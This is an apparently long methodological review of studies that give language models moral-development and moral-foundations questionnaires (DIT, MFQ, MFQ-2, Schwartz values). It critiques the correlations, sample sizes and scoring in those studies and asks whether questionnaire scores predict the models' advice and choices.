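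Psychologists have compared moral stages with moral foundations in people since at least 2012, when Baril and Wright published *Different Types of Moral Cognition*. *Relation between Social Conservatism* reports two studies that used the MFQ with a test of moral competence, which is related to the DIT and comes from the same cognitive tradition. People with higher moral competence tended to put less weight on the "binding" foundations (loyalty, authority and purity). But the correlations were rather weak overall and only partly matched the predictions. The paper concludes that the two traditions use conceptually different constructs.

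Even a clear negative correlation could come from politics, since conservatives tend to score higher on the binding foundations. In 1983, Emler and colleagues argued that conventional and principled adults differ in political ideology rather than development. *Morality vs. ideology* (2002) reports an experiment that also found political bias in the test. Accounting students' scores have shifted when they answered as an extreme liberal or conservative, although their moral development presumably didn't change between sittings.

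The test's defenders accept that it is related to politics. The University of Alabama gives typical correlations of 0.40 to 0.65 between DIT scores and political attitudes. People's MFQ and vignette scores for the same foundation correlate no more strongly than that. The defenders argue that DIT scores also predict outcomes such as moral comprehension and prosocial behaviour better than political attitudes alone can. This is a good reply to the claim that the test measures *only* politics, but a particular respondent's score still has a political component.

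High P-scores went with particular verdicts, at least among the experts Rest used to mark the top of the scale. He chose professionals in political science and philosophy because they got the highest scores in early studies. They were also "quite consistent in their action choices", and the test now has an experimental index of humanitarian liberalism that counts how often a respondent chooses as they did.

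Scores on the Defining Issues Test may also partly reflect verbal ability. Sanders, Lubinski and Benbow (1995), in *Does the Defining Issues Test Measure Psychological Phenomena Distinct From Verbal Ability?*, found that adolescents in the top 0.5% of intellectual ability scored higher than college freshmen four to five years older. The University of Alabama maintains that the test predicts things that verbal ability doesn't. Still, a difference in P-scores between a small language model and a large one may come partly from a difference in reading comprehension.

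Both problems affect any comparison between the DIT and the MFQ across models. Kirgis found that models rated the vignettes much as liberal Americans do. If some models lean more liberal than others, they might get higher P-scores and lower authority scores, and the correlation would look like evidence about moral reasoning when it reflected political leaning.

### Language models on the DIT

Tanmay and colleagues gave seven models five of the six original stories and four new ones. In one new story, Timmy must choose between officiating at his best friend's wedding and fixing a bug that threatens customers' privacy. They left out a story about a doctor asked to give a fatal overdose because most models wouldn't answer it. To reduce the effect of position, they used eight orders of the considerations and six orders of the possible decisions, for a total of 48 prompts per story.

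The models date from 2023 or earlier and are now of historical interest. PaLM 2 declined to respond to the story about an escaped prisoner, so the table includes only the eight stories that all the models answered.

| Respondent | P-score, eight stories |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 58.8 |
| ChatGPT, December 2022 | 56.4 |
| Llama 2 | 52.9 |
| PaLM 2 | 52.2 |
| ChatGPT, July 2023 | 51.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 49.5 |
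| Random ranking | 31.3 |
| GPT-3 | 31.2 |

GPT-3 needed a shorter prompt and tended to pick whichever considerations came first, third, fifth and seventh in the list, so its near-random score is not evidence of how it judged the stories. The other models' scores span only about nine points, which leaves little variation to correlate with another test.

GPT-4 scored 55.7 across all nine stories, and Tanmay and colleagues describe it as the only model in the range of graduate students, but this comparison is loose. Without the prisoner story, the December 2022 version of ChatGPT is in that range too. The human ranges also come from the original stories, but four of the nine used here were new, and the researchers themselves decided which of the new considerations were principled.

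Scores varied far more between stories than between most of the models. Every model answered that an employer should hire a minority applicant despite local prejudice, but their P-scores on this story were low. In a later study, ChatGPT scored 22 on it and 71 on Timmy's story. A human panel would probably call hiring the principled decision, but the models scored low because they ranked less principled considerations highest.

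In that later study, *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?* (2024), Khandelwal, Agarwal and colleagues translated the stories with Google Translate, had native speakers check most of the translations, and gave the stories to GPT-4, ChatGPT and Llama 2, which are all old models now. ChatGPT averaged 48 in English, 45 in Chinese, 42 in Russian and 26 in Hindi. The low Hindi score looks like a language problem, because nothing suggests that ChatGPT had a less mature morality for Hindi speakers.

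The Russian results are more informative. P-scores were high in both English and Russian, but the decisions often differed between the two languages, especially for GPT-4 and Llama 2. Khandelwal and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned the values of Russian-speaking societies, though they add that the choice of stories could also explain the difference. Whatever the cause, a model could rate principled considerations as important in both languages and still reach different decisions on the same story.

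*Potential Benefits of Employing Large Language Models in Research in Moral Education* (Han, 2023) used a shorter version of the test, with three stories and eight questions per story. Each question offers one reason from each schema. The May 2023 version of ChatGPT chose the principled reason on 11 of the 24 questions, for a score of 45.8. That put it at the 40th percentile of 1,596 undergraduates.

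Han then asked ChatGPT to draw moral lessons from Martin Luther King's *Letter from Birmingham Jail* and apply them to the escaped prisoner, who has led an exemplary life since his escape. ChatGPT had earlier said that a neighbour should report him, citing the law and accountability. Now it said she shouldn't, citing rehabilitation, mercy and the good of the community, so both its verdict and its reasons changed. But this was one conversation, and ChatGPT may just have been following Han's instruction to take the letter's lessons into account.

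No published study seems to have given the same models both the DIT and another moral instrument, so whether they rank models alike is untested. Comparing results from separate studies doesn't help much. *MoralBench* and Tanmay and colleagues both tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a version of Llama 2, but three models are too few even to calculate a confidence interval, and the *MoralBench* scores mostly measure how similar the models' answers are to people's.

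### Stages without the test

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) returned to Kohlberg's original method of scoring explanations. The study asked 13 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to respond to six dilemmas in their own words. Other language models then assigned each response to one of Kohlberg's stages. The study did not administer the DIT, so the models did not rank a list of considerations and have no P-scores.

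The judges put 86% of the responses at Stage 5 or 6 and 10% at Stage 4. Kasat and colleagues compare this with a human distribution of about 20% at Stages 5 and 6 and 50% at Stage 4. Asking a model to reason step by step or to answer as a moral philosopher made no significant difference. Kasat and colleagues call this pattern "moral ventriloquism", by which they mean that training has taught models the language of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally precedes it.

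The 86% may be too low. In the breakdown by model, only two of the 13 gave Stage 4 responses, at about 11% each, which would be less than 2% of all responses. The human comparison is less well supported, because Kasat and colleagues attribute it partly to the Moral Machine experiment, which didn't assign anyone to a stage.

They also report intraclass correlations above 0.90 across the six dilemmas, and interpret this as near-robotic consistency. An intraclass correlation is roughly the share of variation that comes from stable differences between the things measured:

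$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{variance between subjects}}{\text{variance between subjects} + \text{error variance}}$$

According to the paper's appendix, the correlation treats the models as subjects and the dilemmas as raters. The version of the formula it names ignores differences in average stage between dilemmas. Suppose one model scores 6 on five dilemmas and 4 on the sixth, and another scores 5 on the first five and 3 on the sixth. The correlation would be 1, although both models dropped two stages on the last dilemma. If every model gave Stage 5 answers to every dilemma, the correlation would be undefined. A high value therefore means that the models kept their order across dilemmas, even if each model's stage changed from one dilemma to another.

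The paper also reports a separate correlation for each model, although this design doesn't produce one, and describes DeepSeek V3.1's as "notably low" in one caption. The dilemma averages are easier to interpret. The average stage barely changed from one dilemma to the next, ranging from 5.28 for a story about stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem.

The choice of dilemmas may explain some of this. When Han asked ChatGPT to explain its answers in 2023, it gave principled reasons for Heinz and the school newspaper but appealed to law and order for the escaped prisoner. Khandelwal and colleagues, who may have tested a different version, found the same contrast in ChatGPT's rankings, with P-scores of 46 for Heinz, 53 for the newspaper and 21 for the prisoner. Free explanations and the DIT therefore roughly agree on these three stories. Kasat and colleagues used only Heinz of the three,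 and they might have found more variation if they had included the prisoner.

The judges could be another source of uniformity. Developers train models, including the judges, to discuss moral questions in terms of rights and dignity. The three judges' average ratings were close, from 5.35 to 5.47, but judges can have the same average and still disagree about individual responses. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend checking the ratings against human ones.

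They offer a coding model, Qwen3-30B Coder, as a partial control because they believe it had less training in moral discussion. They write that it used a sparser moral vocabulary and reached lower stages. But its average stage was 5.33, higher than GPT-4o's 5.22 and the 5.00 of Qwen3-32B, a general model of about the same size. So only the vocabulary result supports their explanation.

### Principled reasons for either decision

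In Kasat and colleagues' study, nearly all models broke the rule in the stolen food dilemma, and nearly all followed the rule in a dilemma about a doctor telling the truth. The average stages were similar, at 5.28 and 5.32 respectively, so a high stage wasn't associated specifically with breaking rules or following them.

This could be coherent, since a person may think that hunger justifies theft and that a patient has a right to the truth, and defend both views with principles. The models disagreed on some dilemmas, such as Heinz and an overcrowded lifeboat. Comparing the stages of the models that chose differently would tell us more, but Kasat and colleagues don't report that comparison. GPT-4's results in English and Russian come closer to it, because GPT-4 gave different verdicts on the same stories and its P-scores were high in both languages.

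Kasat and colleagues argue that some models are incoherent because their reasons and their choices belong to different stages, which they call "moral decoupling". The gap was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B. But someone has to assign each choice a stage, and in one of the paper's charts, rule-breaking counts as the principled action. By that standard, a model that keeps a promise out of respect for the other person's autonomy would look decoupled. In Kohlberg's theory, people at the same stage can defend opposite decisions, which is why the DIT's P-score excludes the decision.

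The same feature lets a model's P-score rise without any change in the model's decisions. Suppose a model says that Heinz should not steal the drug, and ranks considerations about the law first, second and fourth, and a principled one third. Its P-score for the story is 20. Further training then teaches it that good answers to moral questions mention rights and justice. It still says that Heinz should not steal, but now it ranks the three principled considerations first, and its score is 90. The new ranking might reflect a change in how it thinks about theft, or only a preference for sentences that mention rights and justice.

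The DIT partly guards against respondents who pick impressive language without following the argument. Each story includes items that sound lofty but are meaningless, which such respondents tend to choose. Tanmay and colleagues describe these items but don't report how often the models ranked them highly. Even a model that avoided them all might still choose among the meaningful items by how principled they sound.

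The Utilizer score, another of the test's indices, measures how well the considerations a respondent ranks highest match their decision on the same story. It would be useful here because a model that ranks the same principled items highest whatever it decides should match poorly on some stories. Both studies that used the full DIT format collected decisions and rankings together, so the data needed to calculate the score already exist for the older models.

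## Do questionnaire scores match the choices and advice models give in dilemmas?

People are more likely to ask a chatbot whether to report a colleague or confront a friend than to ask it to rate its agreement with a statement about authority. Psychologists call the match between a test score and behaviour in realistic settings *ecological validity*. Researchers can check this match in a model by comparing its questionnaire scores with the advice it gives, or the action it picks, when values conflict.

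Jung and colleagues did this for the MFQ and two questionnaires about prejudice. The Ambivalent Sexism Inventory has 22 statements on two subscales, hostile sexism (the view that women are rivals who want control over men) and benevolent sexism (the view that women are pure and need men's protection). The Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale has eight items, including the statement that Black people would be as well off as white people if they tried harder. Each of the 17 models, all from 2024 or 2025, answered every item five times, with one item per request.

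### Three correlations between questionnaires

Based on studies of people, the researchers expected three relations between the questionnaires, and the models' scores showed all three. The last column of the table adds Fisher's interval for 17 respondents.

| Pair of scores | Expected from human studies | Correlation across models | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism and racism | Moderate, positive | 0.47 | −0.01 to 0.78 |
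| MFQ authority and benevolent sexism | Weak to moderate, positive | 0.43 | −0.06 to 0.75 |
| MFQ fairness and hostile sexism | Weak, negative | −0.37 | −0.72 to 0.13 |

Jung and colleagues write that this confirms the expected relationships in language models, but every interval includes zero. The intervals are also too narrow, because many of the models are closely related. All three correlations have the predicted sign, which would happen one time in eight if there were no real relationships and the three results were independent. So the data weakly support the theory but don't establish any individual relationship.

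The paper calls this convergent validity, but uses the term more loosely than Campbell and Fiske, who meant agreement between different measures of the same construct. Sexism and racism are different constructs, as are fairness and hostile sexism, so the correlations are evidence about how constructs relate to each other (the nomological network). None of the questionnaires includes a second measure of authority or fairness, so the three correlations can't show whether two tests of the same moral foundation agree.

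The correlation between authority and benevolent sexism may also come partly from overlapping content. One of the six MFQ authority items is the statement that men and women each have different roles to play in society. A model that rejects this statement scores lower on authority and will probably also reject the idea that men should protect and provide for women.

### When the answer options change places

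Before comparing the questionnaires with anything else, the researchers checked whether small changes to the prompt affected the answers. They reworded the items, changed the colon at the end of the prompt to a question mark, and reversed the order of the answer options. Each number kept its label when the order was reversed, so 5 still meant "strongly agree" but came first in the list. A model that chooses by meaning, or one that tends to pick high numbers, should give the same answers in either order.

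With the options in reverse order, 13 of the models kept an average of 58% of their MFQ answers, ranging from 40% for the smaller Llama 3.1 to 72% for the larger one. Some answers would have changed even with the same prompt. The punctuation change gives an idea of how many, since the same 13 models kept an average of 90% of their MFQ answers after it. Most of the additional changes after the reversal must therefore come from the order of the options.

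Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model, is an extreme case. On the racism scale, it kept all its answers when the punctuation changed and none when the options were reversed. A model that always picks the same position in the list would produce this pattern, and its score would not measure racism.

These percentages aren't the reliabilities that the ceiling formula uses, because they count a shift from "slightly agree" to "moderately agree" the same as a shift from one end of the scale to the other. If all models shifted a little in the same direction, their rank order might hardly change. But a preference for certain positions in the list of answers can affect the correlations between questionnaires. The MFQ's agreement items and the sexism inventory both list disagreement first, and agreeing usually raises the authority or sexism score. A model that favours the end of the list will therefore tend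 to score high on both, which could partly explain the 0.43.

The same habit can't explain the negative correlation between fairness and hostile sexism, which is the smallest of the three but the hardest to attribute to response habits. The habit would raise both scores together and make the correlation more positive, so the true correlation may be more negative than −0.37.

### Advice on 227 dilemmas

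Jung and colleagues measured behaviour by asking the models for advice on everyday dilemmas, each linked to one foundation. The dilemmas about care, fairness and loyalty came from an existing collection, DailyDilemmas. It had too few on authority and purity, so the researchers searched Reddit advice forums for posts that resembled the MFQ items on those two foundations. GPT-4o rewrote the posts as short dilemmas, and one of the researchers removed the unsuitable ones. Choosing dilemmas that resembled the questionnaire should, if anything, have made the models' advice more likely to match their questionnaire scores.

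Each dilemma specifies an action that upholds or violates the foundation. GPT-4o classified the advice as favouring that action, opposing it or ambiguous. The score is the share of dilemmas in which the tested model's advice clearly supported the foundation. The researchers dropped Centaur, a version of Llama trained on data from psychology experiments, because it didn't follow the instructions well enough.

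| Foundation | Number of dilemmas | Lowest score of 16 models | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 60 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Loyalty | 43 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Purity | 44 | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| Care | 37 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Fairness | 43 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

They then correlated each MFQ score with the advice score for the same foundation, and described all the correlations as negative or weakly positive. They concluded that the MFQ has low ecological validity for language models and that its scores don't reflect how the models behave.

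With 16 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.50 before its interval excludes zero. A correlation of 0.20 would have an interval from −0.33 to 0.63, which includes every correlation that seems plausible between people's MFQ and vignette scores. The weak positive correlations are therefore compatible with a relation as strong as the one between two well-established moral tests in people. The negative correlations are better evidence against the questionnaire, but a mildly negative one would still be compatible with a modest positive relation.

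We also can't confidently say from this study that, for the moral foundations, the questionnaires agree better with each other than with the advice. If MFQ authority correlates at 0.43 with benevolent sexism and at 0.10 with authority in the advice, the difference between the two correlations is less than one standard error on Fisher's scale, treating the samples as independent.

### What the advice scores measure

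Comparing the differences between models with the differences between repeated runs, using the published averages and standard deviations, gives a reliability of roughly 0.7 to 0.9 for the five-run average advice scores, depending on the foundation. Noise between runs would therefore shrink a true correlation by about a sixth at most, so it isn't the main problem.

The choice of dilemmas could matter more. The most and least deferential models differ by only 0.11 on authority, or about seven dilemmas out of 60. A different set of 60 might rank the models differently, and repeating the same dilemmas can't show whether it would.

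The scoring also treats ambiguous advice the same as advice against the foundation, so a model that explains both sides and leaves the decision to the user will appear to give little weight to any of the five values. Gemma 3 1B has the lowest score on authority, care and purity and is within 0.01 of the lowest on loyalty and fairness. Such a small model may well give muddled advice, which seems a better explanation for its low scores than a general lack of moral concern.

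Two of the researchers checked GPT-4o's judgements on 100 pieces of advice, and 88 matched the human label. The mismatches were typically on long answers. Some models write much longer answers than others, so GPT-4o may misjudge those models more often, which could change the order of the scores. If its error rate were the same for every model, the scores would be closer together but in roughly the same order.

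Even with perfect labels, the score couldn't show the reasons behind a model's advice, because the judge only decides which action the advice favours. One of the dilemmas is whether to report a colleague's underperformance to a manager. Advice to report could reflect respect for the manager's authority or fairness to the coworkers who do the extra work, while advice against it could reflect loyalty or kindness.

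A dilemma also sets one value against another, whereas the MFQ asks about each value alone. Suppose model A scores 5 on both authority and care on the MFQ, and model B scores 3 on authority and 1 on care. Model A scores higher on authority, but when obeying a boss would hurt somebody, model B may be more likely to recommend obedience, because only model B scores authority above care. Each model's advice would then match its questionnaire answers, even though the model with the lower authority score was more likely to recommend obedience. Subtracting each model's average over the five foundations from its scores before correlating them would partly correct for this.

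The paper reports correlations between MFQ scores and advice only for matching foundations, so it doesn't test discriminant validity, meaning whether each score is more closely related to advice on its own foundation than to advice on the others. Reporting the full multitrait-multimethod matrix, with five foundations each measured in two ways, would also help.

The study has no human comparison for the advice task either. The researchers recruited 150 Americans, but only to see how often people change their answers when an item is reworded. Nobody knows how well people's MFQ scores would predict their advice on these 227 dilemmas, so it is unclear how high a correlation to expect from models.

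### Format, caution and size

Jung and colleagues suggest two reasons for the mismatch between questionnaires and behaviour, one of which is format. All three questionnaires use fixed scales with numbered options, while most users ask open questions and get paragraphs in reply. A preference for agreeing or for options in certain positions can affect several questionnaires at once, which is a form of method variance, but it has no obvious effect on free-form advice. Contreras found a similar gap between self-report and behaviour in 25 models.

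The other reason is that questionnaire items are often blunt. Developers train models to reject sentences like "Women are too easily offended." A request for a reference letter contains no such statement, so the training may not affect the letter. If some models have had more of this training than others, they will score lower on both sexism and racism, and the two sets of scores will correlate. The correlation of 0.47 might then mainly reflect how strongly each model rejects offensive statements about groups.

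This explanation fits the prejudice scales better than the MFQ. Few developers would train a model to avoid agreeing that compassion is a crucial virtue, so the explanation gives little reason to expect a mismatch on care. Caution could lower purity and authority scores, though, because some of their items cover more sensitive topics, such as chastity and the roles of men and women.

For sexism and racism, questionnaire scores correlated negatively with behaviour, in some cases strongly. Model size may account for some of these results. The researchers measured racism in behaviour by asking models to recommend five neighbourhoods from a list of 20 to a user who was either white or Black, then comparing how prosperous the recommended neighbourhoods were. The gap in favour of white users was 0.01 for Gemma 3 1B and 2.37 for Gemma 3 27B. In the Qwen 2.5 family, it was 0.86 for the smallest model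 and 3.21 for the largest. Yet the larger models tended to score lower on the racism questionnaire.

A tiny model may not have learned which parts of Chicago are rich. Larger models have learned more about cities, and more about which answers to a racism questionnaire are acceptable. This difference alone could make the questionnaire and the behaviour disagree. It could also make the two prejudice questionnaires agree, if larger models reject offensive items more reliably. The housing gap would be just as harmful to users, but this possibility is a reason to compare models of similar size before concluding that a low questionnaire score goes with more biased behaviour.

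The sexism measure counts stereotypical words in reference letters for a woman called Kelly and a man called Joseph, but its word list is flawed. The list of stereotypically feminine "communal" words includes "her" and "him" but not "his". The phrase "her dedication" in Kelly's letter therefore adds to the count, while "his dedication" in Joseph's letter doesn't. This raises every model's sexism score, especially for models that use a lot of pronouns. The moral advice scores don't have this problem, but the negative result for sexism needs to be retested with a corrected word list.

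### Declared and enacted values in ten models

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave people and models the same two tasks, which provides the kind of human comparison that the advice study lacks. They used a different theory, Shalom Schwartz's account of ten basic human values. Benevolence and universalism are close to the moral foundation of care, and tradition and conformity have something in common with authority. Other values, such as achievement, power and hedonism, concern what people want from life and aren't specifically moral. The results are therefore evidence about questionnaires and choices in general, and only indirectly about moral tests.

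The questionnaire was the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire, in which respondents rate how much they resemble the people in short descriptions. To test the models' choices, the researchers collected 3,000 situations from Reddit about work, money, education, relationships and ethics. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 each wrote ten actions per situation, one for each of ten values. The researchers divided each situation's 20 actions into five questions with four options each, for 15,000 questions in all. In a sample of 50 questions, experts asked to pick the action that matched a given value were right 91.3% of the time.

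Each respondent gets two sets of ten scores, one for how highly they rated each value on the questionnaire and one for how often they chose the actions that express it. Huang and colleagues report an average correlation between the two sets of 0.32 for ten models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3. For 47 American adults, it was 0.41. They call this mismatch a "knowledge-action gap" that models share with people.

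A separate experiment makes it unlikely that the models misunderstood the options. When Huang and colleagues told four of the models to pick the action that best expressed a named value, the models picked correctly 88.7% of the time on average. Accuracy fell somewhat when they were told to answer as a person who holds that value, by as much as 6.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on achievement. Two of the four models had written the actions, which may have made the task easier for them. Still, models that can identify the action expressing a value this often could have made choices that matched their questionnaire answers much more closely.

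### What the small gap from people implies

The difference between 0.32 and 0.41 is too small to support the claim that models are more hypocritical than people. Each profile has only ten values, so a correlation from a single profile is very uncertain. As a rough guide, Fisher's interval for a correlation of 0.32 across ten points runs from −0.39 to 0.79. Averaging over ten models barely reduces this uncertainty, because their choice profiles are nearly identical, with pairwise correlations between 0.99 and 1.00.

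The correlation between questionnaire scores and choices may also be similar in models and people because their average profiles are so alike. The average model and the average person correlate at 0.91 on the questionnaire and at 0.99 on the choices. If two groups have nearly the same questionnaire profile and nearly the same choice profile, the correlation between the two profiles has to be similar in both groups. The paper doesn't make clear whether 0.41 is an average of 47 individual correlations or a correlation between two group averages. If it comes from group averages, it adds little information beyond the 0.91 and 0.99 correlations.

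If 0.41 is instead an average over individuals, noise has probably lowered it more than it has lowered the figure for models. Each person answered about 110 questions, and when a question was repeated with its options reordered, people gave the same answer only 69.4% of the time. Most of the models answered all 15,000 questions under five wordings of the prompt. With less noise in the human answers, the gap between people and models might be wider.

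The choices may also depend more on the options than on anyone's values. In a situation about a struggling relative, the action written to express benevolence may be better advice than the one written to express power. Sensible respondents would then choose it whatever their questionnaire answers were. This would explain why ten models from different companies and countries gave almost identical profiles that also match the average person's. Nearly all the variation would come from the shared effect of the items, in the terms Kriegmair and Wulff used for word ratings.

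The models' choices were nearly identical. Their questionnaire profiles differed a little more, with correlations above 0.85 for every pair that didn't include Gemini and an average of 0.70 between Gemini and the others. Because the choices varied so little between models, the 0.32 measures profile agreement for nearly a single shared profile and is almost no evidence about rank-order agreement.

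The Portrait Values Questionnaire is a standard instrument for people, but even their answers matched their choices only moderately. A correlation of about 0.3 in models therefore doesn't prove that a questionnaire doesn't work on them, since the same task might produce a low correlation for any respondent.

The questionnaire seems to be less stable than the choices for models. When the researchers changed the wording of the prompt, questionnaire scores varied by 9.3% of their average, compared with 2.5% for the choices. This instability may explain some of the mismatch between the two.

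### Short answers, long answers and arguments

Jung and colleagues recommend open-ended formats because they are closer to how people use chatbots. These formats would help most if a model expressed the same values in one open-ended answer as in another. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, tested whether models do this, using small open models from five families, including Llama 3 and Gemma 2, all of which are now old. They tested each model before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

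In the short format, a model chose between two actions in each of the 1,360 situations in DailyDilemmas. In one, Emma has to decide whether to disclose her health status publicly. Disclosure stands for honesty, courage and compassion, among other values, and silence stands for privacy and independence. The researchers used TrueSkill, a method for rating players in team games, to work out which values mattered. Each choice counts as a match between two teams of values, and a value that is often on the winning side gets a high rating.

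In the long format, the model wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those based on the values it preferred most. GPT-4o then labelled the values in each argument. If privacy first appears in the second of ten arguments, its position is 0.2. A value's score is its average position over all the situations where it appears, with the sign reversed so that earlier values score higher.

Ratings from short answers correlated weakly with scores from long ones, and assistant training improved the match modestly. Scores from long answers also correlated weakly with each other when the number of arguments differed, although scores from lists of 10 and 20 arguments were closer to each other than either was to scores from lists of five. Consistency was higher for everyday dilemmas than for questions about public issues such as crime and automation.

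Short and long open-ended answers also agreed weakly, although the two formats differed only in length. This makes it harder to attribute the mismatch between questionnaires and advice to fixed response options. A researcher who replaced the MFQ with requests for advice might therefore get one ranking of values from short replies and a different one from long replies.

Part of the disagreement may come from the scoring. Nair and Wang used a list of 301 values, many of which must appear in only a few situations, so their ratings will be noisy. The score for long answers also ignores how often a value comes up, so a value that a model mentions once, in its first argument, outranks one it mentions second in every answer. And the order of arguments may not measure the same thing as a choice between actions. A person who decides to keep a secret might still begin by acknowledging the case for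 honesty.

### Several measures of one ranking

When a single questionnaire fails to predict behaviour, it may just have measured the respondent's values poorly. To address this, *Virtue Semantics* (2025) ranks virtues by their importance to a model in several ways and checks whether the rankings agree. It then keeps only the models whose rankings are consistent enough, combines each model's rankings into one, and tests whether this combined ranking predicts the model's actions when virtues conflict.

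This sequence is better than comparing one questionnaire with one task. If the separate rankings disagree, there is no settled ranking to compare with behaviour. If they agree, combining them reduces the noise, and a failure to predict choices is harder to blame on a single bad measure.

The models were versions of Llama 3, Gemini and GPT-4, which newer models have since replaced. All were somewhat inconsistent across the measures. Even the most consistent model's ranking did not fully match its choices in simple dilemmas. The comparison covers only three model families, so it mainly concerns profile agreement.

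A stable ranking of virtues could also fail to predict even consistent choices, because it leaves out how much is at stake in each case. Someone who thinks honesty matters more than kindness may still praise a child's terrible drawing, because the lie is trivial and the truth would hurt, but refuse to lie in court to spare a friend's feelings. To test whether a ranking predicts choices, researchers would need dilemmas in which the stakes on both sides are about equal, or a measure of how high they are.

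## Do the correlations between many questionnaires resemble those found in people?

If a care score reflects concern for suffering, it should rise with empathy and fall with callousness. Psychologists test a new scale partly by checking such relations, and researchers can do the same with language models by giving them many questionnaires. Jung and colleagues looked at three pairs of scores, but had too few models to establish any single relation. Two studies from 2026 used more tests.

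### What goes with what in people

The human data for this comparison come from Atari and colleagues, who developed the MFQ-2. In September 2021, they tested 1,410 people, 82% of them American and the rest from India and Canada. They had too many scales for one sitting, so they divided the participants into six samples. Everyone took both versions of the MFQ, and each sample also took some of the other scales. They registered 18 predictions in advance, three for each foundation.

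One scale measures social dominance orientation, a preference for some groups in society to stand above others. Items in the table that begin with "valuing" come from the Schwartz Value Survey, in which people rate how important each value is as a guiding principle in their lives.

| MFQ-2 foundation | Correlations with the three predicted scales |
|---|---|
| Care | Empathic concern 0.63, valuing benevolence 0.50, psychopathy −0.30 |
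| Equality | Support for redistribution 0.56, valuing social justice and equality 0.29, social dominance −0.18 |
| Proportionality | Preference for rewarding merit 0.50, belief in a just world 0.29, valuing success 0.22 |
| Loyalty | Group loyalty 0.78, collectivism 0.59, valuing loyalty and security 0.50 |
| Authority | Valuing tradition and obedience 0.76, right-wing authoritarianism 0.69, left-wing authoritarianism 0.06 |
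| Purity | Religiosity 0.72, valuing devotion, cleanliness and self-discipline 0.72, disgust sensitivity 0.40 |

Seventeen of the 18 predictions held. The exception was left-wing authoritarianism, which the researchers expected to go with low authority scores.

Some of the correctly predicted correlations are weak, though. Valuing social justice and equality has a correlation of only 0.29 with MFQ-2 equality, compared with 0.51 with care. Social dominance is also more closely related to care (−0.36) than to equality (−0.18). So two scales with "equality" in their names can be only weakly related in people.

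Other correlations are odd. People who more strongly preferred rewarding merit tended to score higher on all six foundations, including equality (0.42), and those with more psychopathic traits tended to score higher on equality (0.32) and purity (0.43). Perhaps some participants tended to agree with whatever they read, which would raise all these correlations.

The human pattern also varies between countries. In an earlier study of 19 populations, Atari and colleagues found that the foundation with the strongest links to the other five was authority in 14 populations, loyalty in Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Argentina, equality in Belgium, and proportionality in Morocco. A model that doesn't match a mostly American sample may therefore still resemble people elsewhere.

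### MOSAIC's nine questionnaires

*MOSAIC* (Coppolillo and Ferrara, 2026) is a benchmark of 642 items from nine questionnaires and four choice games. The questionnaires include the MFQ-2, most of the scales behind the human correlations above, and the Myers-Briggs personality test. Coppolillo and Ferrara gave all the items five times to Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B, three models from 2024 and 2025 that newer versions have replaced.

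The models' correlations often differed from those found in people. Empathic concern correlated positively with care, as in people, but much more strongly (0.95), and psychopathy correlated negatively with care. Other correlations had the opposite sign from the human ones. Social dominance correlated positively with care (0.76), and egalitarianism, a score from the Schwartz survey, correlated negatively with MFQ-2 equality (−0.62). Tradition correlated negatively with loyalty, and security correlated negatively with authority, although both correlations are strongly positive in people.

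Coppolillo and Ferrara conclude that the models may lack coherent internal representations of ethical foundations. They argue that noise can't explain the reversals because each model gave nearly the same answers every time. But they also say that the experiments only validate the benchmark and don't support general conclusions about language models, which is hard to reconcile with their claim about internal representations.

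### Fifteen rows, three models

The paper doesn't state how many observations each correlation is based on, but the asterisks that mark statistical significance imply that there are 15, which is three models times five runs. Coefficients of 0.76 in absolute value have three asterisks in one cell and two in another, and coefficients of 0.64 have two in one cell and one in another, so the cut-offs must be almost exactly 0.76 and 0.64. With 15 observations they are 0.760 and 0.641. The higher cut-off would be 0.78 with 14 observations and 0.74 with 16.

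Coppolillo and Ferrara therefore seem to have counted each run as a separate respondent. A model's total for a foundation can range from 6 to 30, and its standard deviation over the five runs was never more than 1.4. The 15 rows thus form three tight clusters, one for each model, and the correlation depends almost entirely on where those clusters lie. The paper offers the low variability as evidence against noise, but it also means that the extra runs add little information.

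Three points often line up by accident. Suppose two questionnaires have nothing in common, and three models' scores on each are independent draws from a bell curve. The chance that their correlation is larger than $x$ in either direction is

$$P(|r| > x) = 1 - \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin x$$

| Size of correlation | Chance of exceeding it with three models and unrelated tests |
|---|---|
| 0.51 | 66% |
| 0.62 | 57% |
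| 0.76 | 45% |
| 0.95 | 20% |

With 15 rows, a correlation gets at least one asterisk when it is larger than 0.51. If the rows were independent, we would expect about four of the paper's 72 correlations to look significant by chance. If each model's runs were identical, about two-thirds of the correlations between unrelated questionnaires would look significant. In the paper, 42 of the 72 (58%) did. All 72 come from the same three models, so the closeness of 58% to two-thirds isn't a formal test, but it shows that many asterisks would be unsurprising here even if the questionnaires were unrelated.

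The reversed signs are weak evidence too. Suppose that across a large population of models, social dominance and care had exactly the human correlation of −0.36. A random sample of three models would still show a positive correlation 32% of the time. For egalitarianism and equality, with a human correlation of 0.29, the sign would be wrong 36% of the time. (In general, for a true correlation $\rho$, the chance is $(1-|\rho|)/2$.)

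Such correlations could arise from Gemini's questionnaire scores, which were clearly lower than the other two models' on equality and belief in a just world, and higher on empathic concern. When one of three models differs sharply from the others on two scales, those scales will correlate strongly whatever they measure. The three models answered the Schwartz survey similarly overall, so the negative correlation between egalitarianism and equality may come from small differences in egalitarianism combined with Gemini's low equality score.

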